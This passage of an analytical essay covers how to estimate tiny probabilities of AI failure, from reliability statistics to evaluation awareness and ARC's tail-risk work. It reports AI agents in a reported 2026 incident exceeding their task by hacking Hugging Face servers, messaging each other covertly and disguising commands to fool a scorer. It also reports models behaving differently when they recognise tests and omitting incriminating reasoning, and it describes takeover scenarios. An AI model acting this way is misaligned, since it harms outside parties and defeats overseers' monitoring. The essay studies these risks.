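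Testing can't easily reveal how far the failures are from independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, the system would be about a thousand times less reliable than the engineers believed, yet a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures. An AI developer who multiplies together the failure rates of several safeguards around a model is also assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

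Faster testing does help with systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing are enough to reach the same standard for a system that receives one input a month, if testers can try each input in a tenth of a second. The testers would need to produce realistic inputs at that speed and know the correct response to each.

### Using only the beliefs that an assessor can defend

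If the result depends mostly on the prior, the assessor has to be able to justify that prior. Few people can defend a full probability distribution over failure rates, but they may have good reasons for one or two points on it. In 2011, Peter Bishop and colleagues proposed conservative Bayesian inference, which uses only those points. Among the priors that fit the assessor's stated beliefs, it uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

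Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). Human drivers in the United States have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Suppose a company aims for a rate a hundred times lower, and an assessor is 90% sure before road testing that its cars have achieved it. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

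In the worst prior, the cars that meet the goal only just meet it, and those that don't are only just worse than human drivers, which makes the two kinds as hard to tell apart as possible. After n miles without a fatal accident, the odds that the cars are safe enough are:

Posterior odds = prior odds × e^(n × (human rate − goal rate))

The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts only 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million. The rule of three, which ignores prior beliefs, requires 275 million.

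So the method doesn't always require more testing than the alternatives. It also avoids the belief inertia of complete ignorance, but it does so by relying on a stated belief, and changing that belief from 90% to 10% makes the required testing about seven times longer. No number of miles could convince this assessor that the cars are better than the goal, because the worst-case prior gives that possibility zero probability.

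*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, November 2025) extended the method with a general formula for the worst-case probability that software will handle its next m demands correctly. The assessor can divide the possible failure rates into any number of ranges and state a probability for each. The formula covers test records with failures as well as failure-free ones.

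Their comparison shows that a complete prior can add a lot of confidence without anyone noticing. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be failure-free, or 82% confidence for the next 1,000. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and discarded its shape within each range. The same claims then required between about 39,000 and 52,000 failure-free demands. Assumptions about the shape, which few assessors could defend, had been replacing roughly 90% of the testing.

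The difference between the two priors grows after a failure. After one failure, an assessor with the uniform prior needs about twice as many demands to make the same claim. With the worst prior, if the assessor has set the ranges too broadly, no number of later successes is enough to make it.

Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. In an example from Winkler and colleagues, a newborn tested positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders that had previously produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. A cautious statistician might use the rule of three and assume that the test gives false alarms as often as 3 times in 13,000, which would give the baby about a 2% chance of having the disorder. With Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the false alarm rate, 1 in 14,000,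 the chance was about 5%. The cautious assumption about the test therefore made the disorder look less likely than it was. Similarly, someone who cautiously overestimates how often an AI monitoring system raises false alarms will take its real alarms too lightly.

### When a clean run says little about the next

These calculations assume that runs are independent, but failures often cluster. A driverless car in unusual weather may make one mistake after another, and a program with corrupted memory may keep failing until someone restarts it. Successes can cluster too, if all the test inputs happen to be easy or the checking procedure misses every failure.

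Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that failure-free tests can eventually lower confidence in a system if the assessor allows for correlation between test runs. In their example, the assessor wants to show that a safety system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and is 75% sure before testing that it fails at most once in 100,000. Suppose the assessor also sees a 1% chance that the runs are positively correlated, so that one success makes another more likely. The worst prior assigns this 1% to a system that is slightly worse than required and whose runs all have the same outcome. Such a system has about a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

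| Clean runs | Worst-case confidence if runs are certainly independent | Worst-case confidence with a 1% chance of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

The confidence falls because a long failure-free record is unlikely even for the good system. Under the worst prior, that system fails on average once in 100,000 demands, so it has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million without a failure. A system that always repeats its first result is far more likely to produce such a record.

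The collapse depends on some very pessimistic assumptions. One is that only bad systems have correlated runs. If the assessor instead divided the 1% between good and bad systems in the same proportion as the rest of the probability, confidence would rise and then drift back towards 75%, but never fall below it. Another is that a good system only just meets its goal. If the 75% were the probability that the software had no faults, confidence would level off at about 98.7%. Salako and Zhao think some nuclear safety systems are simple enough that they might have no faults, but that driverless cars are not, because they depend on machine learning.

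A few failures can therefore be more reassuring than none. If a system fails early and then succeeds thousands of times, its runs don't all turn out alike, and the long clean run can bring confidence close to certainty. Testers can also check directly whether their tests work, for instance by planting known faults and seeing whether the tests catch them.

The results of language model tests may be correlated for many reasons. Testers often generate their requests from one template and grade all the answers with one automatic grader, so a single flaw in either could affect every run. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be an extreme case.

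### Extrapolating from near misses

If a model refuses a thousand dangerous requests, its pass-or-fail record does not show whether it ever came close to complying. With language models, researchers can sometimes find out. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, then usually picking one at random using those probabilities. Researchers can multiply the probabilities of each piece of a particular harmful answer to calculate how likely the model was to give it, even if the chance was one in a billion and the answer never appeared.

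Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast failures that a small test would miss. Most of them worked at Anthropic. They call the probability that a request produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, and their method has four steps:

1. Collect between 100 and 1,000 test requests from the same source as the requests the model will receive after release.
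2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each.
3. Take the ten highest, convert each into a score of −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare such a request is.
4. Extend the line to rarer requests, which would appear only in a larger deployment.

Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by a quarter of its current value each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

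| Number of requests | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

Testers who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no harm. But according to the forecast, a million requests would probably include one that produces harm about once in 340 attempts. Small errors in the figure for 1,000 requests grow larger in the forecast. If that figure were really 1 in 320,000, the forecast for a million requests would be about 1 in 61.

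To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests about each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents, and tried them on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to predict the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). The forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have missed by a factor of thousands on average.

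The method did better than a simpler one that fits a standard curve to all the requests instead of concentrating on the most dangerous ones. The simpler method's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method. The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 requests would produce a specific harmful answer, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. In a smaller experiment, they sampled the model's replies repeatedly and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous request would work more than half the time.

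Forecasts this accurate are useful to a developer who has seen no failures and wants to know whether to expect some. They are less useful for showing that a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept, because being wrong by a factor of thousands could reverse that conclusion.

The forecasts also rest on an assumption about the tail, the rarest and most dangerous requests. According to a theorem about extreme values, the highest of many independent measurements tends, under fairly general conditions, to follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow the type that produces a straight line, the Gumbel distribution. They base this on an analogy between searching harder for a bad request by trying more of them and training a language model for longer, which shrinks its prediction errors along a similar line. They acknowledge that a small test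 may not reach far enough into the tail for the theorem to apply.

Their experiments support the assumption only up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They expect the method to work for deployments with billions of requests, but say that checking this would cost too much. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, almost as far as titotal's extrapolation from known terrorist attacks to one that kills everyone. Unlike the extrapolation for asteroids, this one has no physics to support it.

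The method also assumes that the requests don't change after release. People who want to misuse a model will change their requests when the first attempts fail, and other users will find new uses for it. Even if the requests stayed the same, the line could miss a danger with a different cause. Suppose one request in a million contains a phrase that reliably makes the model misbehave. A test of 1,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of containing no request with that phrase, and the ten highest scores would then be the same as if the phrase had no effect.

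## When safe and dangerous systems behave alike

A dangerous model might pass every test, just as a safe one would, if it can tell tests from real use or misbehaves only when it reads a rare phrase. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the probability that the model is dangerous. A critic of P(doom) can argue that almost all the evidence about an AI catastrophe has this defect.

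### Why evidence might never settle the probability

The critic can accept Bayes' theorem and grant the forecaster unlimited computing power. A probability is canonical if people who hold different reasonable scientific theories would all reach roughly the same number from the available evidence. An asteroid's chance of hitting Earth is canonical because repeated measurements of its path bring astronomers' estimates closer together, whatever they believed at first. With AI, the critic argues, theories that predict catastrophe and theories that predict safety both fit everything that has happened so far. Another year without a catastrophe is about equally probable under both, so it barely changes the odds between them.

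Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 90% if the alarming theories are true and 1% if the reassuring ones are. Carol thinks the alarming theories are 1,024 times as probable as the reassuring ones, and Dan thinks the reverse. Carol's overall probability of a catastrophe is then 89.9%, and Dan's is 1.1%. If they see evidence that is four times as probable under the reassuring theories as under the alarming ones, Carol's probability falls only to 89.7% and Dan's to 1.0%.

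A method of choosing priors that favours simple theories can produce a factor as large as 1,024. An ideal reasoner writes each theory as a computer program and halves its prior for every extra binary digit the program needs. But a program's length depends on the programming language. If the alarming theories take ten fewer digits than the reassuring ones in Carol's language, she gives them priors 1,024 times as large. Either Carol or Dan could put a translator in front of the other's programs, so the length of the translators limits how far their priors can differ.

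Real disagreements about AI can look like differences in the language people use to describe it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without such AI. Yudkowsky mocked the comparison with a parable about an "Asteroid of Immortality". Someone who thinks in terms of surgery may find a good outcome simple to describe and a takeover by deceptive AI complicated, while Yudkowsky finds the takeover simple.

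The mathematics shows that Carol and Dan will stay far apart if they start far apart and the evidence barely favours either side, but not that either condition holds for AI. Nobody has measured how many digits a theory of AI catastrophe takes, and the translators give only a maximum for the disagreement. With a starting factor of 8 instead of 1,024, Carol would put the probability of catastrophe at 80% and Dan at 11%. A single observation 100 times as probable under the reassuring theories as under the others would lower their estimates to 7.6% and 1.1%. The critic has to assume that nobody can make such an observation before it is too late.

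### Partial identification

Economists have studied a similar problem with ordinary data. From about 1990, the American economist Charles Manski developed the theory of partial identification, which deals with cases where people can only narrow an unknown quantity to a range, however much data they collect.

Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 companies whether an AI system has caused them a serious accident. Of the 700 that answer, 70 say yes. If none of the 300 silent companies had an accident, the true share is 7%. If all of them did, it is 37%. Asking a million companies would make both figures more exact, but as long as 30% don't answer, the range will be 30 percentage points wide. The regulator can narrow it only by making an assumption, for example that the silent companies had accidents at the same rate as the others, which gives 10%. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that conclusions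 become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

The critic thinks that the history of AI so far is compatible with any risk estimate from 1% to 90%, and that a forecaster's prior determines which number they report. Belief inertia requires extreme priors, but Carol and Dan would fail to converge even from moderate ones if the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 1.

But the AI range of 1% to 90% is less firm than the regulator's, because its limits depend on which theories someone has counted as reasonable. The regulator's 7% and 37% are hard limits, because each silent company either had an accident or didn't.

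### Evidence that people read in opposite directions

Some evidence changes people's minds in different directions. If a new model finds thousands of unknown security flaws, one person may see an ability that would help AI escape control, while another may see a chance for defenders to repair the flaws before criminals find them.

A simple model shows how much this could delay agreement. Suppose two people's odds differ by a factor of about a million, which is 20 doublings, and each observation widens or narrows the gap by one doubling at random. They will need 25 observations on average to agree if 10% of observations widen the gap, 200 if 45% do, and 1,000 if 49% do. If more than half do, they may never agree. The philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have proved that rational people can move permanently further apart on the same evidence if each gives zero probability to something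 the other considers possible.

This problem differs from the first because two people can revise their estimates in opposite directions only if each assigns the evidence a likelihood ratio other than 1. They disagree about the likelihoods, and they can sometimes settle that by argument or experiment. One remedy is for them to agree in advance on an observable event that would precede a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources, and on whether it would raise or lower both their estimates. If they agree only that the event must come first, they could still dispute its meaning afterwards.

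### What counts as a permanent loss

Forecasters also have to define the catastrophe. Some people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent by watching for any finite period, because humanity might recover later. A computer program that simulates possible futures and counts the catastrophes has to stop each simulation at some point, so it will misclassify some futures. Two forecasters who use different programs will therefore be estimating the probabilities of slightly different events.

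The mathematics shows that some error is unavoidable, but not that the error is large. The proven minimum halves with each digit added to the program that gives the verdicts, so 20 more digits would lower it by a factor of about a million. People also manage well enough with other losses that are permanent in the same sense, such as death, for which life insurers accept a death certificate. A forecaster can avoid the difficulty by choosing an event with a deadline, such as AI killing a billion people by 2050, though this leaves out catastrophes that kill nobody or come later.

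### Whether ordinary knowledge helps

An opponent of the critic imagines a planet that no meteor has ever hit. Its inhabitants see one the size of the Moon approaching and can work out from physics and geology what it will do. The opponent argues that people can likewise learn an enormous amount about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and that an ideal reasoner could use this knowledge to settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Such a reasoner could even simulate, atom by atom, a million civilisations building superintelligent AI. People on both sides already defend their views with claims about how the world works, which others can check.

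The critic agrees about the meteor, because the inhabitants know the mechanism from watching other objects fall. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. One theory might be that AI systems learn to deceive their developers and eventually take over, and another that companies and governments keep correcting their mistakes. If both theories predict the same algorithms and politics up to today, learning more about either subject can't help anyone choose between the theories. The critic adds that computing power doesn't supply the correct laws of cause and effect that a simulation needs, and that somebody would still have to decide which simulated endings were catastrophes.

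Evidence about one part of a theory may not bear on its last step, as the critic says. Someone who learns that AI systems deceive people can still expect institutions to cope. But the critic also assumes that the two theories predict the same present, and in many real disagreements they don't. Someone who expected trained systems to deceive their developers gave a higher probability to seeing deception by 2026 than someone who thought the idea far-fetched. How much they can learn about catastrophe from seeing deception depends on how closely the two are connected, which ordinary knowledge can help them judge.

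### The lowest probability that tests can reach

The critic's problem can be stated exactly for a single AI system. Suppose again that the system has a 10% prior probability of being dangerous and that safe systems pass every test. Suppose also that 30% of dangerous systems would pass every test the assessor could run, perhaps because they recognise when they are being tested.

Among 1,000 such systems, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous, and 30 of the dangerous ones pass everything. However long the testing continues, at least 930 systems will still have perfect records, and 30 of those will be dangerous. The probability that a system with a perfect record is dangerous therefore can't fall below 30/930, or about 3.2%. In general:

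Lowest probability = πe / (πe + 1 − π)

Here π is the prior probability of danger, and e is the share of dangerous systems that would pass every test.

| Prior probability of danger | e = 1% | e = 10% | e = 30% | e = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.33% | 3.2% | 9.1% | 25% |

The probability gets close to this floor after a few passed tests. If the other 70% of dangerous systems each have an independent 50% chance of passing each test, five passes lower the probability from 10% to about 3.5%. A million more passes would lower it by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

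The assessor will rarely know e. A Bayesian can average over its possible values, as with any unknown likelihood, and get a single probability. An assessor who keeps the 10% prior but won't assume anything about e can say only that, after unlimited passes, the probability is between 0 and 10%. To narrow that range, they need a different kind of evidence, such as a test that dangerous systems can't recognise.

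A dangerous system that recognises most tests can still be caught by running enough of them. If it recognises 95% of tests and misbehaves one time in ten when it thinks it is in real use, it will fail one test in 200 on average, and its chance of passing 1,000 tests is below 1%. A more cautious system might never fail a test if it misbehaved only when it was almost certain that it wasn't being tested, though it would then miss many opportunities to misbehave in real use.

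### How well models recognise tests

In 2024, when Anthropic tested whether its model Claude 3 Opus could find a particular sentence in a long text, the model wrote that someone might have put the sentence there to see if it was paying attention. Researchers have since measured how well models can tell tests from real use, an ability they call evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 AI models could tell tests from real use. It showed them 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the user seemed to want a practical result or to be measuring the model's performance. Each model was scored using up to five questions, chosen because they drew out its ability best. The score is how often the model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen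 piece of real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. An earlier study by Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 83% overall, and up to 95% on records of models carrying out tasks with software tools.

These scores depend partly on the method. Whichever model was judging, it tended to judge records written by Claude models to be real use, and which model wrote a record explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. The records of real use came from public sources, which may differ from a company's private traffic. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

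The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked. It didn't measure how often they reason about being tested unprompted, or whether they behave differently when they do. Some models write out their reasoning before acting, which gives a partial answer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the exact purpose of behavioural tests. As Li and colleagues note, Apollo Research saw this model reason about being tested in up to a third of some runs. Anthropic reported that the rate for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 20% to 80% during training.

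Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test requests and real ones in all six models it examined. This suggests that the models' written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how much they notice, though it doesn't mean they used the difference.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to the Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspecting a test. The model then mentioned being tested in 0 to 40% of cases instead of 80%, and its rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Suppressing these features may have had other effects, so reduced suspicion may not explain the whole increase. But the result makes it hard to assume that the original 0% would hold outside tests.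 The wiki also reports that models are much less likely to suspect a test when OpenAI bases it on real user traffic, so designing tests this way can make a clean result more informative.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A failure can be much stronger evidence than a pass. In the example with the 3.2% floor, safe systems never fail, so one failure would raise the probability of danger to 100%. Real systems that are safe overall do make mistakes, so a failure is strong evidence of danger only if such systems would rarely make that kind of mistake.

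In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that uses a computer to work through a task on its own. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified security flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

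OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

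The agents were trying to pass their tests. An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be broken into using the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their records and reject any flag obtained improperly. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 aimed to learn about the scorer or gain access to it. OpenAI had never switched on the check for improperly obtained flags, so the calculated flags would have been accepted.

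Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did. About 7% of the records contained commands that agents had disguised as other commands. These were mostly small experiments in fooling the scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

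These agents recognised that they were in a test and misbehaved anyway. A model that recognises a test may try harder to satisfy whatever it thinks is grading it, rather than behave better, and here that led to an attack on a real company. The attack refutes the theory that AI agents will not break into other companies' systems unless told to, because under that theory it had a probability close to zero.

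The attack is much weaker evidence of how often such things would happen in ordinary use, because OpenAI had set the agents hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards against hacking. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so agent misconduct isn't limited to one prototype, even if this attack was unusually large.

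The investigation also had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had no access to the prototype. OpenAI defined the period they could study and could remove confidential details from their report. There was too much material for people to read, so the researchers relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them. Some readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that OpenAI had too much control for the investigation to count as independent. These limits make it more likely that the researchers missed serious misconduct than that they invented it, since OpenAI accepts that the attack took place.

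### A clean record after the attack

OpenAI then tested whether its next model would do something similar. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how researchers took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag that an agent could reach only by attacking systems outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra mounted none and solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI warns that this doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

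*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, points out that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of these runs. OpenAI calls such reasoning metagaming and considers it harmless in itself, but a model would need it to get around monitoring. If Astra recognised the test whenever it reasoned about grading, those runs are weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

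A model that attacked as often as Sol whenever it didn't suspect a test would have about a 1 in 3,200 chance of making no attacks in ten such runs. The absence of attacks in the remaining runs is therefore strong evidence that Astra isn't such a model, unless Astra also suspected a test in those runs and didn't write it down.

OpenAI also simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which should look more like real use. Astra still sometimes exceeded its authority, but it received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is better evidence than a perfect score on an obvious test. But the flags were based on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the reduction could therefore come from what Astra leaves out of its reasoning. The newsletter Transformer quotes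 OpenAI as admitting that it probably couldn't detect Astra secretly underperforming on purpose.

OpenAI treats these results as evidence that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it does more of what its developers intend, while a LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, treats some of the same improvements as possible warning signs. Both readings could be consistent with Bayes' theorem, because a clean record is evidence for whichever hypothesis made it more probable. Someone who thinks that dangerous models usually hide bad behaviour, while safe ones make honest mistakes, could take a perfect score as evidence of danger. But they would need to have expected more failures from a safe model than from a dangerous one before seeing the result, and they couldn't also have treated failures as evidence of danger.

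### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. The copies could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work, they might gain control of its AI development while governments and armies depended on its systems.

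The 50% measures how far agents have come, not the probability that they will complete the remaining steps. In her account, agents would still have to pursue a goal for much longer and hide from people instead of from a scorer, and companies would have to keep giving them computing power and authority. The attack is evidence about cooperation between agents and their willingness to break rules, but it provides little evidence about those later steps. The most direct evidence would come from examining whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which OpenAI's terms didn't allow the investigators to do.

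The agents' motives also matter. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) states that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, but that METR knew of none taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The attack the following month was far larger than earlier cases, yet the agents still mainly wanted a passing score. An agent that doesn't want power could still cause a disaster, because control of other people's computers is useful for many goals. But an agent that wants only to pass a test has less reason to keep that control once the test is over.

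How much the attack should change someone's P(doom) depends on how probable it was in a world that never suffers an AI catastrophe. Before the attack, Ana put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and Ben put it at 0.1%. If both think the attack was three times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe, Ana's estimate rises to 25% and Ben's to 0.3%. But the attack can only be three times as probable there if it had at most a one in three chance in a world that avoids catastrophe. Someone could reasonably think that a company which gives thousands of agents impossible hacking tasks will get a result like this in almost any world. If the attack had a 90% chance even in a world that avoids catastrophe, Ana's estimate can rise to 11% at most.

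## Whether reading a network's internals can supply the probability

If some dangerous models pass every test, no amount of testing can bring the probability of danger below a certain floor. A model's weights determine how it responds to any input, so examining them might reveal dangers that tests miss. Nobody can interpret the weights of a large model today, but that may change. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for ways to use a model's weights to calculate how likely it is to do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so.

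### The problem in mathematical form

In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), ARC imagines a powerful AI assistant that reads descriptions of engineering projects and suggests what to do. It must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. ARC wants to estimate:

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn at random from D

D is a specified distribution of inputs, here a rule for generating project descriptions at random. M(x) is the model's suggestion for description x. C is a catastrophe detector, a program that outputs 1 if the suggestion would cause a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

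Running the model on many random inputs and counting the catastrophes can't estimate tail risk, the probability of behaviour too rare to show up in ordinary sampling.

Such small probabilities matter partly because they could expose a model hiding its intentions. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will occasionally mistake a test for real use and misbehave. If this happens once in a trillion tests, nobody will see it. But a catastrophic plan is too complicated to produce by accident, so a safe model's probability of producing one should be far lower still. ARC thinks even a rough estimate of this probability could distinguish the two models, because the estimate would have a likelihood ratio far from 1, while every test result has a ratio of about 1.

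ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose the detector gives 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately with about a million runs and multiply the results. This would take about 3 million runs in total, whereas someone who didn't know about the conditions would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe.

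The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. In ARC's example, researchers know the conditions are independent because they understand the model, the detector and the inputs. For a real network, most of the work would be finding the conditions and determining how they are related.

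### Searching for rare inputs

Researchers can also make the rare event more common and then correct for having done so, which statisticians call importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under a new one, then:

P(catastrophe) = average, over inputs drawn from q, of p(x)/q(x) if x causes a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't

Suppose a phrase appears in one request in a million. Testers generate 1,000 requests, put the phrase in half of them, and see 50 harmful answers, all to requests with the phrase. They have made the phrase 500,000 times more common, so they divide the observed rate of 5% by 500,000 and estimate that one request in 10 million gets a harmful answer.

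This method requires testers to know roughly where to look. An alternative, activation extrapolation, makes some use of the network's internals, unlike extrapolation from outputs alone. Researchers run the network on ordinary inputs, record its activations (the numbers it calculates internally while processing an input), and estimate how often they would reach the values that produce the rare output.

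Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on three small language models with one, two and four layers. As a harmless substitute for a catastrophe, they used the model ranking a particular word or word fragment, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. They tried eight kinds of random input, including strings of English words and fragments of computer code, and chose targets whose true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found these probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. They allowed the estimation methods only as much computation as about 65,000 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target even once.

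Wu and Hilton tested two importance sampling methods. One sampled an input word more often if it tended to push the model towards the target. The other changed whole inputs step by step, so it could also find combinations of words that had this effect. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because combinations matter more in larger models.

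Their main extrapolation method split the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combined the first part from each run with the second part from each of the others. This turned 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

Both importance sampling methods beat this one, which beat a simpler method that fitted a bell curve. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton acknowledged that black-box methods performed better, though he said the distinction between black-box methods and those that use internals is blurry. The importance sampling methods used some internal information, because they calculated how small changes to the input would affect the output.

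A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. If a model misbehaved only on such an input, any search for inputs that cause misbehavior would fail. Someone who understood the function could still estimate the probability of that output by treating it as random, without finding an input that produces it. If there were 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, they would put the chance at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

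Researchers have since applied importance sampling to the randomness in a model's answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected their estimates for the change. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have about a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

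Methods that use no internal information have improved too. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents one that works on commercial models outsiders can only query. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever the researchers tried both, but the researchers didn't check it on the much smaller probabilities that direct sampling can't measure.

### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

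Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each time it is used. An estimate of zero is off by only 0.0001 percentage points, but a company relying on it could release a model that will cause a thousand disasters in a billion uses. Wu and Hilton therefore used a score based on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate. This score gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty, and their methods often gave zero. They avoided the infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use.

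Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score that doesn't need this adjustment. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the penalty is:

Penalty = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

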